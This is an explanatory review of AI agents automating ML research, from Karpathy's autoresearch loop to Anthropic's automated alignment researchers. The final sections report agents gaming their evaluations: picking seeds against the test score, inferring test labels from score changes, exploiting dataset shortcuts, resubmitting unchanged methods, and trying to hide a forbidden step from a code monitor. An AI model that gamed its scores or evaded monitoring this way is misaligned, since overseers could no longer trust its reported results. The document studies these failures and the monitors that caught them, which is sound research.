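Autoresearch has three main files: one that prepares the data and stays fixed, a set of instructions that a person writes for the agent, and a training script that only the agent edits. The training script has about 630 lines, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*. The agent changes the script, trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU and reads the validation score. It keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version.

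The score is bits per byte (BPB), a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

$$\text{BPB}=\frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2\,\times\,\text{bytes per token}}$$

Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. For example, a model whose tokens average 4 bytes and whose loss is 2.8 per token has a BPB of 1.01. A model with 5-byte tokens and a loss of 3.4 has a BPB of 0.98, so it predicts the text better even though its loss per token is higher.

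Because each run is limited by time rather than by number of steps, faster code allows more training steps. A larger model may learn more from each token but processes fewer tokens in five minutes. The best script therefore depends on the chip and the length of the run.

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) summarises Karpathy's account of running the agent for about two days on a 12-layer model in nanochat, his small language-model project. The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them lowered the validation loss. These improvements added up and carried over to a 24-layer model, which is roughly the size at which nanochat matches GPT-2. Together, they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by 11%.

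This is a useful test of transfer because the larger model took no part in the 700 trials. But the 11% is the combined effect of the changes, so it does not show how much each one contributes. Some of the changes also corrected oversights in Karpathy's code. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention layers, which controls how sharply attention concentrates on particular words, and a set of weights without any regularisation. Fixing these faults improves nanochat but would not help code that never had them.

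Karpathy said a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. Before that round, he told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project where people compete to train a small GPT quickly. The agent then tried changes to the model's design as well as its settings, so part of the second gain came from Karpathy pointing it to good existing work.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts the nanochat speed-ups among "anecdotes about autonomous contributions". It considers public challenges with a long record of human improvements especially useful, because the agents' progress can be compared with people's.

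### Specialist agents with shared results

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, divided the work among several agents, each assigned one area, such as the optimizer, the data or the speed of the code. Before proposing a change, each agent read a summary of all the agents' earlier attempts, including code changes, scores and error messages. Software outside the editable code measured every result, so an agent could not print a better score than it had earned. People set up the searches but did not choose or repair any trials once a search was running.

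The agents worked on three public training recipes. In Parameter Golf, the goal is the lowest bits per byte (BPB) from a model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains for ten minutes on eight H100 chips. NanoChat-D12 is the 12-layer nanochat model, scored on CORE, which combines many language tasks. In Airbench96, the goal is the fastest training run that reaches 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Task | Measure | Start | Best result | Change | Trials |
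|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | BPB (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 |
| Airbench96 | Seconds (lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% | 97 |

The three percentages are not comparable. The Parameter Golf agents started from a recipe at the top of a public leaderboard, which left little to improve. On NanoChat-D12, one agent switched the attention layers from a slow method of calculation to a faster one. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text, and the CORE score rose. The gain is real on this equipment, but it would probably be smaller where the original code already used the faster method.

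Of the 1,197 trials, 45 produced an improvement that the agents kept, and 592 ran properly but did not help. The other 560 crashed, took too long, produced a model that was too big or missed the accuracy requirement. This high failure rate fits Goldie and colleagues' finding that agents produce less working code when they are allowed to change more of it. The agents tended to combine known techniques. By a strict count, 13% of trials changed the model's architecture, and Ning and colleagues do not claim that any of the ideas was fundamentally new.

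They ran three more searches on Parameter Golf to find out which parts of the system mattered. After 200 trials, the specialists reached a BPB of 1.0731, compared with 1.0745 for ten agents without special roles and 1.0754 for a single agent. Agents without access to earlier results reached only 1.0774, less than half the specialists' improvement. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they withheld scores from GPT-4 in their search for loss functions. The advantage of special roles is less certain because it is only 0.0014 BPB and comes from one search of each kind.

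The ten specialists finished about 18 trials an hour, compared with two for the single agent. Extending their search from 200 to 900 trials added only another 0.0009 to the gain, so the first 200 trials had produced about 90% of the total.

### A quality limit with a separate target

Karpathy's loop rewards only better predictions. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, used his training setup for a benchmark with nine other goals. Each search looks for a program $p$ that solves

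$$\min_p\ \text{Target}_j(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{BPB}(p)<1.05,\quad \text{Resources}_j(p)<b_j$$

The target might be the number of parameters, the training time or the memory a finished model needs per request. The BPB limit of 1.05 is slightly looser than the starting program's score. The limits $b_j$ prevent a program from improving its target by making other measures too much worse. In the search for the smallest model, for example, training must not use more memory or computation than it did in the starting program.

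With this design, a change can count as progress even if it makes predictions slightly worse. Suppose a model has eight blocks of layers, each with its own weights. Using one block eight times removes most of those weights but usually raises the BPB. Karpathy's loop would discard that edit, while a search for a smaller model would keep it as long as the BPB stayed under the limit. The agents found this kind of model, known as a looped transformer, and then improved it with learned factors for each pass:

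$$u=h+\alpha_\ell\,\text{Attn}(h),\qquad h_{\text{next}}=u+\beta_\ell\,\text{MLP}(u)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the text, and Attn and MLP are the two parts of the shared block. The factors $\alpha_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$ let each of the eight passes change the representation by a different amount. If each factor is a single number, they add only 16 numbers to the model.

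When agents searched for ways to use less memory, they changed the optimizer. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients for each of the numbers that represent a token. One version the agents wrote keeps a single average per token, so a table of 8,000 tokens with 500 numbers each needs 8,000 averages instead of four million. This version resembles Adam-mini, a published optimizer.

The agents also changed how the program rounded weights. It stored them in a 16-bit format in which the next value above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 and rounding to the nearest value gives 1 again, and the update is lost. The agents' version rounds up or down at random, with odds set so that small updates have the right effect on average. In this example, it rounds up about 13% of the time. Chen and colleagues list 32 such findings, 20 of which a search had accepted as improvements.

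The exact BPB limit has a large effect on the result. A separate experiment tested two simple search methods: sequential search, which keeps one program, and beam search, which keeps up to four. Each method had 30 runs to find the smallest model under three different limits.

| BPB limit | Sequential search: parameters | BPB | Beam search: parameters | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 26.5M | 1.0195 | 23.6M | 1.0185 |
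| 1.05 | 18.9M | 1.0497 | 19.7M | 1.0448 |
| 2.0 | 0.69M | 1.9963 | 0.46M | 1.5030 |

Sequential search used almost all of the allowed quality loss every time. This creates an unusual selection bias, because a model's parameter count has no noise but whether the model qualifies depends on its BPB in one run with one seed. A model at 1.0497 BPB passes by 0.0003 and might fail with another seed, so some of the smallest qualifying models may have qualified by luck.

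Average BPB can also hide a specific weakness. One program cut the memory needed for a 2,048-token request from 33,790 kibibytes to 1. That is half a byte per token, too little to store even the text of the request. The benchmark requires the model's step-by-step predictions to stay close to those it makes when it processes the full text at once. The model therefore probably ignores everything except the most recent text. Its BPB still met the limit, but such a model would be a poor choice for answering questions about a long document.

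### Simple search against elaborate systems

The main comparison tested six harnesses, the software around a language model that controls how it proposes, tests and remembers experiments. Each harness ran with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could use up to 100 experiments per target, including the run of the starting program. Each experiment trained a model on text from ClimbMix for at most ten minutes on one A100 chip, with seed 42. The table shows each harness's Elo rating over all nine targets and the average number of experiments it used. The ratings are comparable only within a column.

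| Harness | How it searches | Elo, Opus 5 | Elo, GPT-6 Astra | Experiments, Opus 5 | Experiments, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | Team of agents | 1729 | 1299 | 85 | 30 |
| Sequential search | One change at a time | 1688 | 1702 | 88 | 100 |
| Arbor | Tree of hypotheses | 1632 | 1460 | 54 | 15 |
| GEAR | Evolution | 1622 | 1835 | 100 | 100 |
| Beam search | Up to four programs | 1439 | 1423 | 97 | 96 |
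| Heuresis | Archive of varied programs | 1350 | 1281 | 100 | 87 |
| TPE | Statistical model of settings | 1039 | – | 100 | – |

Sequential search came second with both models. It is close to Karpathy's loop, except that each round starts a new agent session that reads the saved history, and a limited number of changes may improve quality without improving the target. The more elaborate systems were not consistently better. AutoScientists came first with Opus 5 but fifth with GPT-6 Astra, where it used only 30 of its 100 experiments on average. Arbor used even fewer. The ratings therefore partly reflect how long each system kept working, and AutoScientists might have done much better with GPT-6 Astra if it had used its whole budget.

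Each combination of harness, model and target had only one search, so small differences in rating mean little. Sequential search's second place is more convincing because it held with both models and across nine targets.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a classical method for tuning settings. It divides the settings tried so far into a good group and a bad group, estimates how common each value is in each, and then tries values that are much more common in the good group. Chen and colleagues ran a version made for Karpathy's setup alongside the Opus 5 searches, and it came last on every target.

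| Target (lower is better) | Starting program | Best agent search with Opus 5 | TPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 13.2 | 26.4 |
| Training tokens to reach the BPB limit (millions) | 399 | 152 | 388 |
| Optimizer updates to reach the limit | 761 | 267 | 753 |
| Training time to reach the limit (seconds) | 600 | 210 | 510 |
| Computation per token (million operations) | 239 | 52 | 100 |
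| Peak training memory (gibibytes) | 44.0 | 0.37 | 5.9 |
| Memory per request (kibibytes) | 33,790 | 1 | 17,790 |
| Time to write 512 tokens (milliseconds) | 465 | 50 | 231 |
| Same, after a long prompt (milliseconds) | 642 | 29 | 295 |

TPE could change only a fixed list of numerical settings, while the agents could rewrite the program, for example to make several layers share their weights or to change how it rounds numbers. The comparison shows how much this larger range of changes helps on these targets. It doesn't show that a language model chooses numerical settings better than TPE, since testing that would require giving both the same list.

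### From ten minutes to an hour

To test whether the gains last in longer runs, Chen and colleagues took six programs from the searches and retrained them from scratch for 60 minutes, without changing them further. They measured each program's BPB after 30 minutes and estimated how much of the same resource the starting program needed to reach it. The fourth column shows roughly when the starting program caught up, where they report it.

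| Target of the search | Harness | Saving at 30 minutes | Caught up after | BPB after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | – | – | 0.9295 |
| Training time | Sequential search | 28.5% | 44 min | 0.9662 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 46 min | 0.9647 |
| Training tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 51 min | 0.9478 |
| Training tokens | Sequential search | 34.4% | 42 min | 0.9765 |
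| Optimizer updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | – | 0.9409 |
| Optimizer updates | Sequential search | 39.6% | – | 0.9365 |

Several programs still beat the starting program at four or five times the length of the original trials, but after an hour all six had a worse BPB than it did. The learning-rate schedule explains much of this. In the AutoScientists program for training time, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning and its BPB was the same at 30 and 60 minutes. In the GEAR program, the learning rate fell to 2% of its peak after about 27 minutes. Stretching these schedules over the full hour might preserve more of the gain and would test the programs' other changes more fairly.

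The savings at 30 minutes may also be overstated. A model's loss usually drops quickly when the learning rate falls near the end of training. The found programs had finished this phase by 30 minutes, but a starting program with a schedule for the full hour would not have. Training the starting program with a 30-minute schedule would show how much of the 43.3% remains.

Discoveries from the short searches were more useful as ideas for a new search. Chen and colleagues collected them in a library and gave the library to an agent that searched for the lowest BPB in one-hour runs, while the model stayed at 50.3 million parameters. The best program reached a BPB of 0.9112, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program, and its training loss was 2.8% lower with the same computation. The program used ten ideas from four harnesses, including a shared table of embeddings, a different learning-rate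 schedule and two half-width MLPs in each block instead of one full-width MLP.

The new search had to adapt these ideas before they helped. None of the 56 working programs in its first round beat the starting program, but all 25 in the sixth and last round did. One early idea, running the same MLP twice, raised the BPB to 0.9349. The final gain therefore required many one-hour experiments, so this is a much weaker kind of transfer than taking a program from a short search and training it for longer.

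The search used the "held-out" BPB to choose among its 305 working programs, so 0.9112 includes selection bias. The best two programs differed by only 0.000008, and each ran once, so either could be the better one. But luck can't explain the whole improvement, because 203 of the 305 beat the starting program. The library's contribution is less clear. An equally long search without it could show whether the agent would have found a similar program anyway.

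### Settings that reversed on a new dataset

All of these tests kept the same kind of data. In one longer project, both the dataset and the model size changed, and several earlier choices became harmful. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had an agent design an image classifier over about ten weeks and 100 experiments. The agent started with CIFAR-10 (ten categories), then moved to CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and finally to ImageNet. The model grew from 5.8 million to 22 million parameters between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

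Three of the settings that reversed are forms of regularisation. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less certain of the correct category. Drop-path randomly skips some layers during training. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 5.8M parameters | CIFAR-100, 22M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Removing it: +0.68 | Adding it: +0.77 |
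| Label smoothing | Removing it: +0.13 | Adding it: +0.30 |
| Drop-path | Removing it: +0.46 | Removing it: −0.60 |

It makes sense that regularisation is more useful on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per category compared with CIFAR-10's 5,000, and in larger models, which can memorise the training images more easily. The evidence is stronger for mixup and drop-path than for label smoothing. On CIFAR-10's usual 10,000 test images, 0.13 points is 13 images, which a new seed could easily change.

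Safdar and Saadeldin warn that some differences may come from changes in the test procedure between stages, and the project was a single search. The dataset and model size also changed together, so it is unclear which caused the reversals. A practical problem was that the agent carried its CIFAR-10 settings over to CIFAR-100 and did not recheck them until a person told it to. Recording the dataset, model size and training length for each accepted change would make it easier to tell which ones to retest.

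These reversals don't contradict Karpathy's result. His 20 changes carried over to a larger model, but the task was still language modelling, and many of them fixed faults that probably mattered at any size. The right amount of regularisation depends much more on the model's size relative to its data. An agent could reasonably carry over a corrected attention layer but test mixup again.

The starting design lacked the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers have. The agent's first change added them, which accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 points gained in CIFAR-10 accuracy. Later gains were small, and only 6 of the last 29 ideas in the first stage helped. On ImageNet, the agent tried 18 ideas and gained 0.26 points.

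Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of the agent's caution to the rule that it had to keep or discard each change immediately. They suggest keeping several designs at once, so that a change that doesn't help right away can still lead to a later improvement. The benchmark results on this are mixed. Beam search, which keeps up to four programs, did worse than sequential search with both language models, but GEAR, which evolves a population, came first with GPT-6 Astra. With only 100 experiments, following several designs also leaves fewer attempts to improve each one.

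### Rewriting the optimizer during one run

An agent can also change a training procedure while the model is training. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang et al., 2026) describes OPAL, in which Claude Opus 5.5 monitors a run and rewrites the optimizer's code. It can write a different update rule for each group of weights, change the schedule, or respond when the loss suddenly rises. Unlike the other searches, OPAL carries nothing over to the next run, so it produces a trained model rather than a reusable optimizer.

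OPAL is intended for a new model or dataset that has no tuned recipe, when there is only enough computing time for one serious run. Bai and colleagues took a 162-million-parameter language model with many well-tuned public recipes and changed the conditions by training it on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text, or with a quarter of the usual batch size. OPAL matched or beat the best of five public recipes in each case. The Chinese and Thai results are averages of three runs, while the Kyrgyz and smaller-batch results appear to come from one run each.

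OPAL also improved two image generators. LightningDiT-XL/1's FID (lower is better) fell from 2.18 with the official recipe to 1.83, and RAEv2-B's fell from 3.39 to 3.19. The official recipes may not be hard to beat, since Bai and colleagues say research on image generation usually doesn't tune the optimizer's settings.

An experiment on Amharic text shows how much results depend on the baseline. The experiment used a standard recipe that its developers had applied to 350 languages without tuning it for each one. Scores are in bits per sentence on new text, and lower is better.

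| Starting recipe | Unchanged | Rewritten by OPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Standard with the best learning rate | 80.89 | 80.73 |

OPAL gained 2.37 bits over the standard recipe, but tuning the standard recipe's learning rate alone gained 2.59. Starting from that better rate, OPAL added only 0.16 bits, which could easily be chance, since the paper reports no repeats for this experiment. As with Lion, tuning the baseline removed most of the apparent advantage. However, finding the best learning rate took several training runs, and OPAL got most of the same improvement in one. It could therefore be useful when extra runs are expensive, even if its optimizer is no better than a well-tuned standard one.

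## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are teams of Claude agents that search for training methods to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the first study, published in spring 2026, agents looked for ways to train a preference model from unreliable labels. Their best score was 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. But the agents had used the test scores throughout the search, and one of their methods did not measurably improve a production model when Anthropic tried it. In the second study, published in August, agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. Their methods also worked on larger models and on benchmarks withheld from the agents, although the checks for side effects could have missed moderate losses of ability.

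### Training a strong model from weak labels

Developers rely on people to judge a model's answers, and judging will become harder if models get better than people at the tasks. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model, the teacher, labels the training data, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The student may copy the teacher's mistakes, or it may use what it already knows to do better than the teacher.

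Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{full}}-a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, $a_{\text{student}}$ is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and $a_{\text{full}}$ is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A student with 64.6% accuracy then has a PGR of 0.23, and one with 79.4% has 0.97. A PGR of 1 means that the student is as accurate as it would be with correct labels, which here is 80%. A one-point change in accuracy due to chance would change the PGR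 by 0.05 here.

The main task was preference classification, in which the model sees a prompt with two answers and predicts which one a rater preferred. Reward models learn from the same kind of data, so the agents were in effect searching for a way to train a preference model when many of the labels are wrong. The training pairs came from two public collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined other pairs from these collections with pairs from two reward model benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. In two other tasks, the model judged whether mathematics answers and computer programs were correct.

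### The search

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, such as training only on labels the teacher assigned with high confidence. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a store of code. The agents had no correct labels. They sent their test-set predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours in total, their best PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

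Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. Nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress, although their best PGR was still almost three times the human PGR. In smaller development runs, a fixed workflow also made the agents less effective. When they could plan their own work, they often tested an idea with an experiment that needed little compute before starting a full training run.

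The agents had far more working time than the two researchers, who were also tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones. But some of the agents' methods are simple. One, which reached a PGR of 0.68, trains for two epochs on the half of the data where the teacher is most confident, then for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate. One of the human-tuned methods also used confident labels, so much of the improvement may come from a modest change to a known idea, or it may come from repeated tuning against the test scores instead.

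### The EM posterior method

Another method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness and estimates how far to trust it on each pair. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values, here the correct labels, and refitting a model to them. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which answer is better. Repeat the question with several prompts and with the answers in both orders. The average gives a first opinion, and the spread indicates how stable it is.
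2. Estimate the teacher's reliability on each pair from its confidence, the student's opinion, the stability of that opinion and whether the two models agree. The fit looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, so it needs no correct labels.
3. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label to get the probability that each answer is better.
4. Train the student on these probabilities.
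5. Use the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and recalculate the probabilities, then train once more.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If the teacher prefers answer A, the probability that A really is better is

$$P=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the student's own probability for A, $t$ is how often the teacher chooses A when A is better, and $f$ is how often it chooses A when B is better. Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.3, and $t$ is 0.8. If the teacher is quite reliable on such pairs, with $f=0.1$, the result is 0.77, so the method accepts the teacher's label. With $f=0.4$ the result is 0.46, and the method leans slightly towards B instead.

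The correction depends on the student's own prediction favoring one answer. If $p$ is 0.5, the method keeps the teacher's choice whenever the teacher is better than chance. For example, it keeps that choice with $f=0.4$, where the result is 0.67.

### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on the preference task to the other two tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned score was about half as high. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code than for mathematics.

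A trial on a production model was less successful. Anthropic applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

This trial used the method with a PGR of 0.78, which Wen and colleagues identify as the EM method in their detailed account. It therefore doesn't show whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would help a production model. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* instead reports that the winning method failed on Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's own summary also refers to the "most effective method".

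Wen and colleagues blame the first step of the method. Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences between the answers in the production data, so there was little basis for correcting the labels, as in the example with $p=0.5$. They suspect they asked for its preferences in the wrong way. They had it choose A or B in a single token and did not try having it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used in the search.

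### Unlimited access to the test score

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and the server scored them on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set in practice. The 0.97 therefore includes selection bias.

Some agents exploited this directly. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best test score to help train the next generation, and repeated the process. A lucky score could therefore influence later models. Agents also worked out the correct labels of a few test examples from changes in the score.

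In the earlier PGR example, if each run has one point of noise in accuracy, picking the best of 100 equally good runs would raise the reported PGR by about 0.13. Seed-picking is therefore unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the best method also worked on mathematics, which is further evidence that the improvement is real. But the method's PGR on fresh preference data could be noticeably lower than 0.97.

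The agents found other shortcuts on mathematics and code. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In code, they identified groups of programs written by the same model, some of which were correct more often than others, or ran the programs on tests. These shortcuts can produce good predictions without solving the weak-to-strong problem. Some also worked on the test examples that Wen and colleagues had deliberately made different from the training data, because those examples contained the same patterns.

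Before the search, the researchers removed some patterns that would give away the labels, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty. But they did not predict the shortcuts the agents found, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers therefore ran the main search only on the preference task, which was harder to exploit, and kept the other two for testing the methods. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

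Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same shortcuts. Returning less information with each score is another option, but Wen and colleagues mainly recommend testing the discovered methods on entirely new datasets.

### Training fixes for ten alignment failures

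An earlier, smaller project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also used an agent to fix unwanted behaviour. The agent starts from one example of a model behaving badly and generates similar requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them. It then searches for a mixture of training data and settings that fixes the problem without making the model refuse harmless requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42% on an outside test of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong), with little change on two capability tests. A Llama model improved much less, because the agent had to devote 85% of the training data to preserving the model's general abilities.

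In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents more freedom, letting them change the loss, the data and the model's internal representations. The study also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes its scope better because every failure it covers already had public benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research is more dangerous where only fallible human judgement can catch its errors.

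Four agents first surveyed the literature on each failure. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then repeated this loop in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Read the survey and the team's earlier results, choose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results.
2. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, which rejects it if it uses benchmark data or answers from a stronger model. A second check compares the code with the paper.
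3. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, which posts its scores for the whole team.

In the first study, the agents submitted predictions for individual test examples. In this one, they submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so they could not adjust its answers one at a time.

The search objective combined three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gaps scores 43%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together.

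The table shows the best search scores and the larger models on which Chen and colleagues later repeated the training. Target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters.

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed | Target model → larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | Gemma 2B → Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
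| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | 79% | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | Phi 3.8B → Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | Phi 3.8B → Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | Llama 3B → Phi 14B | 4.7 |
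| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | Llama 3B → Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's wrong belief | 26% | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |

The paper and Anthropic's summary page both give 4.7 as the largest size ratio, from the power-seeking test. The paper's figure of 4.5 refers only to deception.

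### How the second study checked for side effects

Training a model to avoid one behaviour can damage its other abilities. The first study did not need to check for this because its models only classified answers. Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and following precise instructions (IFEval). They disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval for any score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

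Because each test has only 200 or 300 questions, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass this check. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The reward-hacking method, which closed 96% of its gap, also lost 10 points in mathematics. The check rules out a collapse in performance, but some of these methods may well have made the models less useful.

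### Withheld benchmarks and audits

For each failure, Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark that measured the same kind of behaviour with different material, such as a new dataset or task format. The evaluator kept it in an account the agents could not read. For each of the ten failures, the method with the best search score beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark.

They then used the withheld benchmark to choose among the leading methods for two further tests, so it served as validation data for that choice. When they repeated the training on the larger models, the gains on the withheld benchmark persisted. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different family, which makes it less likely that the methods depended on quirks of a single model.

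The other test used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios, talks with the target model over several turns and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The search and the choice of methods in these main experiments did not use Petri scores, so this was a held-out evaluation. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation.

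For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited methods that had done less well in the search. Lower Petri scores are better.

| Method's position in the search | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Selected method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement under audit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Later benchmark gains made little difference to audit results, which is consistent with overfitting to the search objective. Chen and colleagues point out that the small target models may also have reached their limit, or that improvement may continue too slowly to detect with so few methods.

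A search that uses too few benchmarks can easily produce a narrow fix. When agents saw scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two others from the usual set, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the latter meaning the model got worse. Yet it closed 69.4% on the benchmark that the main search had withheld, so a single withheld benchmark can make a narrow method look general. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each searched with a different benchmark, and their best methods produced almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they had not used.

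### What the agents changed

The agents mostly refined known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following published work. Chen and colleagues reran this search with restrictions to see whether the loss or the data mattered more:

| What the agents could change | Best gap closed |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with standard fine-tuning | 6.0% |
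| Any data they could create, with standard fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a loss for matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any part of the method | 26.4% |

The extra loss trains the model to reproduce the frozen copy's predictions, for example the copy's answer to the same question without pressure from the user. The best unrestricted method also shifted the copy's internal representations away from sycophancy, which gave the model better answers to learn from. For sycophancy, freedom to change the loss helped far more than freedom to change the data. But each restriction was tested in only one search, and the comparison uses only search scores.

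### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the target model with three seeds. For all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human idea (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). They worked in teams of five, so the average is about 32 agent-hours.

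The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents learned from roughly 150 attempts per failure. The agents' best score also has selection bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. On three failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, partly because under the geometric mean a method scores zero overall if it fails to improve just one benchmark. A researcher who saw that score could have tried to fix the method.

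In Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several searches, while the human figure averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Both relied mainly on training the model to give its own honest answer when someone pressures it to say something else.

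In another experiment, 30 searches started from the human ideas and 30 started without them. The two groups reached similar scores, so the human ideas did not noticeably help the agents. Every search also began with a survey of published research, so this result doesn't show that human knowledge was unnecessary.

### Monitoring the agents

Chen and colleagues used language models to look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. They confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, much like the seed-picking in the first study. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method.

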